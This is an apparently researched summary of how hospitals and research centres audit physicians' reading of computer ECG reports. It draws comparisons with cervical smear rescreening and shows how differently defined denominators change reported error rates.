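No hospital appears to have published a blind re-read or a planted-error audit of its routine confirmation of computer ECG reports. The closest research is the Mayo Clinic grading study by Kashou and colleagues, which was a single test and didn't measure individual physicians.

The nearest published hospital audit comes from Barts Health in London. In *Quality assuring an outsourced ambulatory electrocardiogram pathway*, Amarin, Issa and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled about 10% of outside companies' reports on ECGs that patients recorded at home with monitors. They checked the content, supporting evidence and urgent notifications of 459 reports in 2022 and found 99% compliance with the hospital's standards. The published account doesn't describe a blind re-read, so the 99% doesn't measure how many errors a fresh reading would find.

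Research centres that read ECGs for large studies monitor their readers more closely. *Quality Control Measures over 30 Years in a Multicenter Clinical Study* describes a centre that checks every quarter how much its readers differ from one another and from their own earlier readings. *Assessment tools for unrecognized myocardial infarction* describes one that tests its readers every quarter and retrains them when necessary. If its staff can't settle a dispute, they can ask a senior reader who hasn't seen the tracing. Hospitals could copy these methods, although research readers apply a fixed coding scheme and physicians write reports for patient care.

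Laboratories that examine cervical smears routinely audit individual technologists. According to *Informatics applied to cytology*, standard practice includes a second review of 10% of the smears a technologist calls negative, or of high-risk smears, and laboratories can use the results to find the abnormalities each technologist missed. The equivalent for ECGs would be a second reading of 10% of the reports a physician signed as normal.

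Error rates from different audits aren't comparable if the audits define them differently. A CDC review found that laboratories had reported false-negative rates from less than 1% to 93%. Some had divided the missed cases by all negative smears instead of by all abnormal ones. Similarly, if an ECG department's physicians missed 20 of the 100 errors in 1,000 reports, it could publish a rate of 2% instead of 20% by dividing by all the reports.
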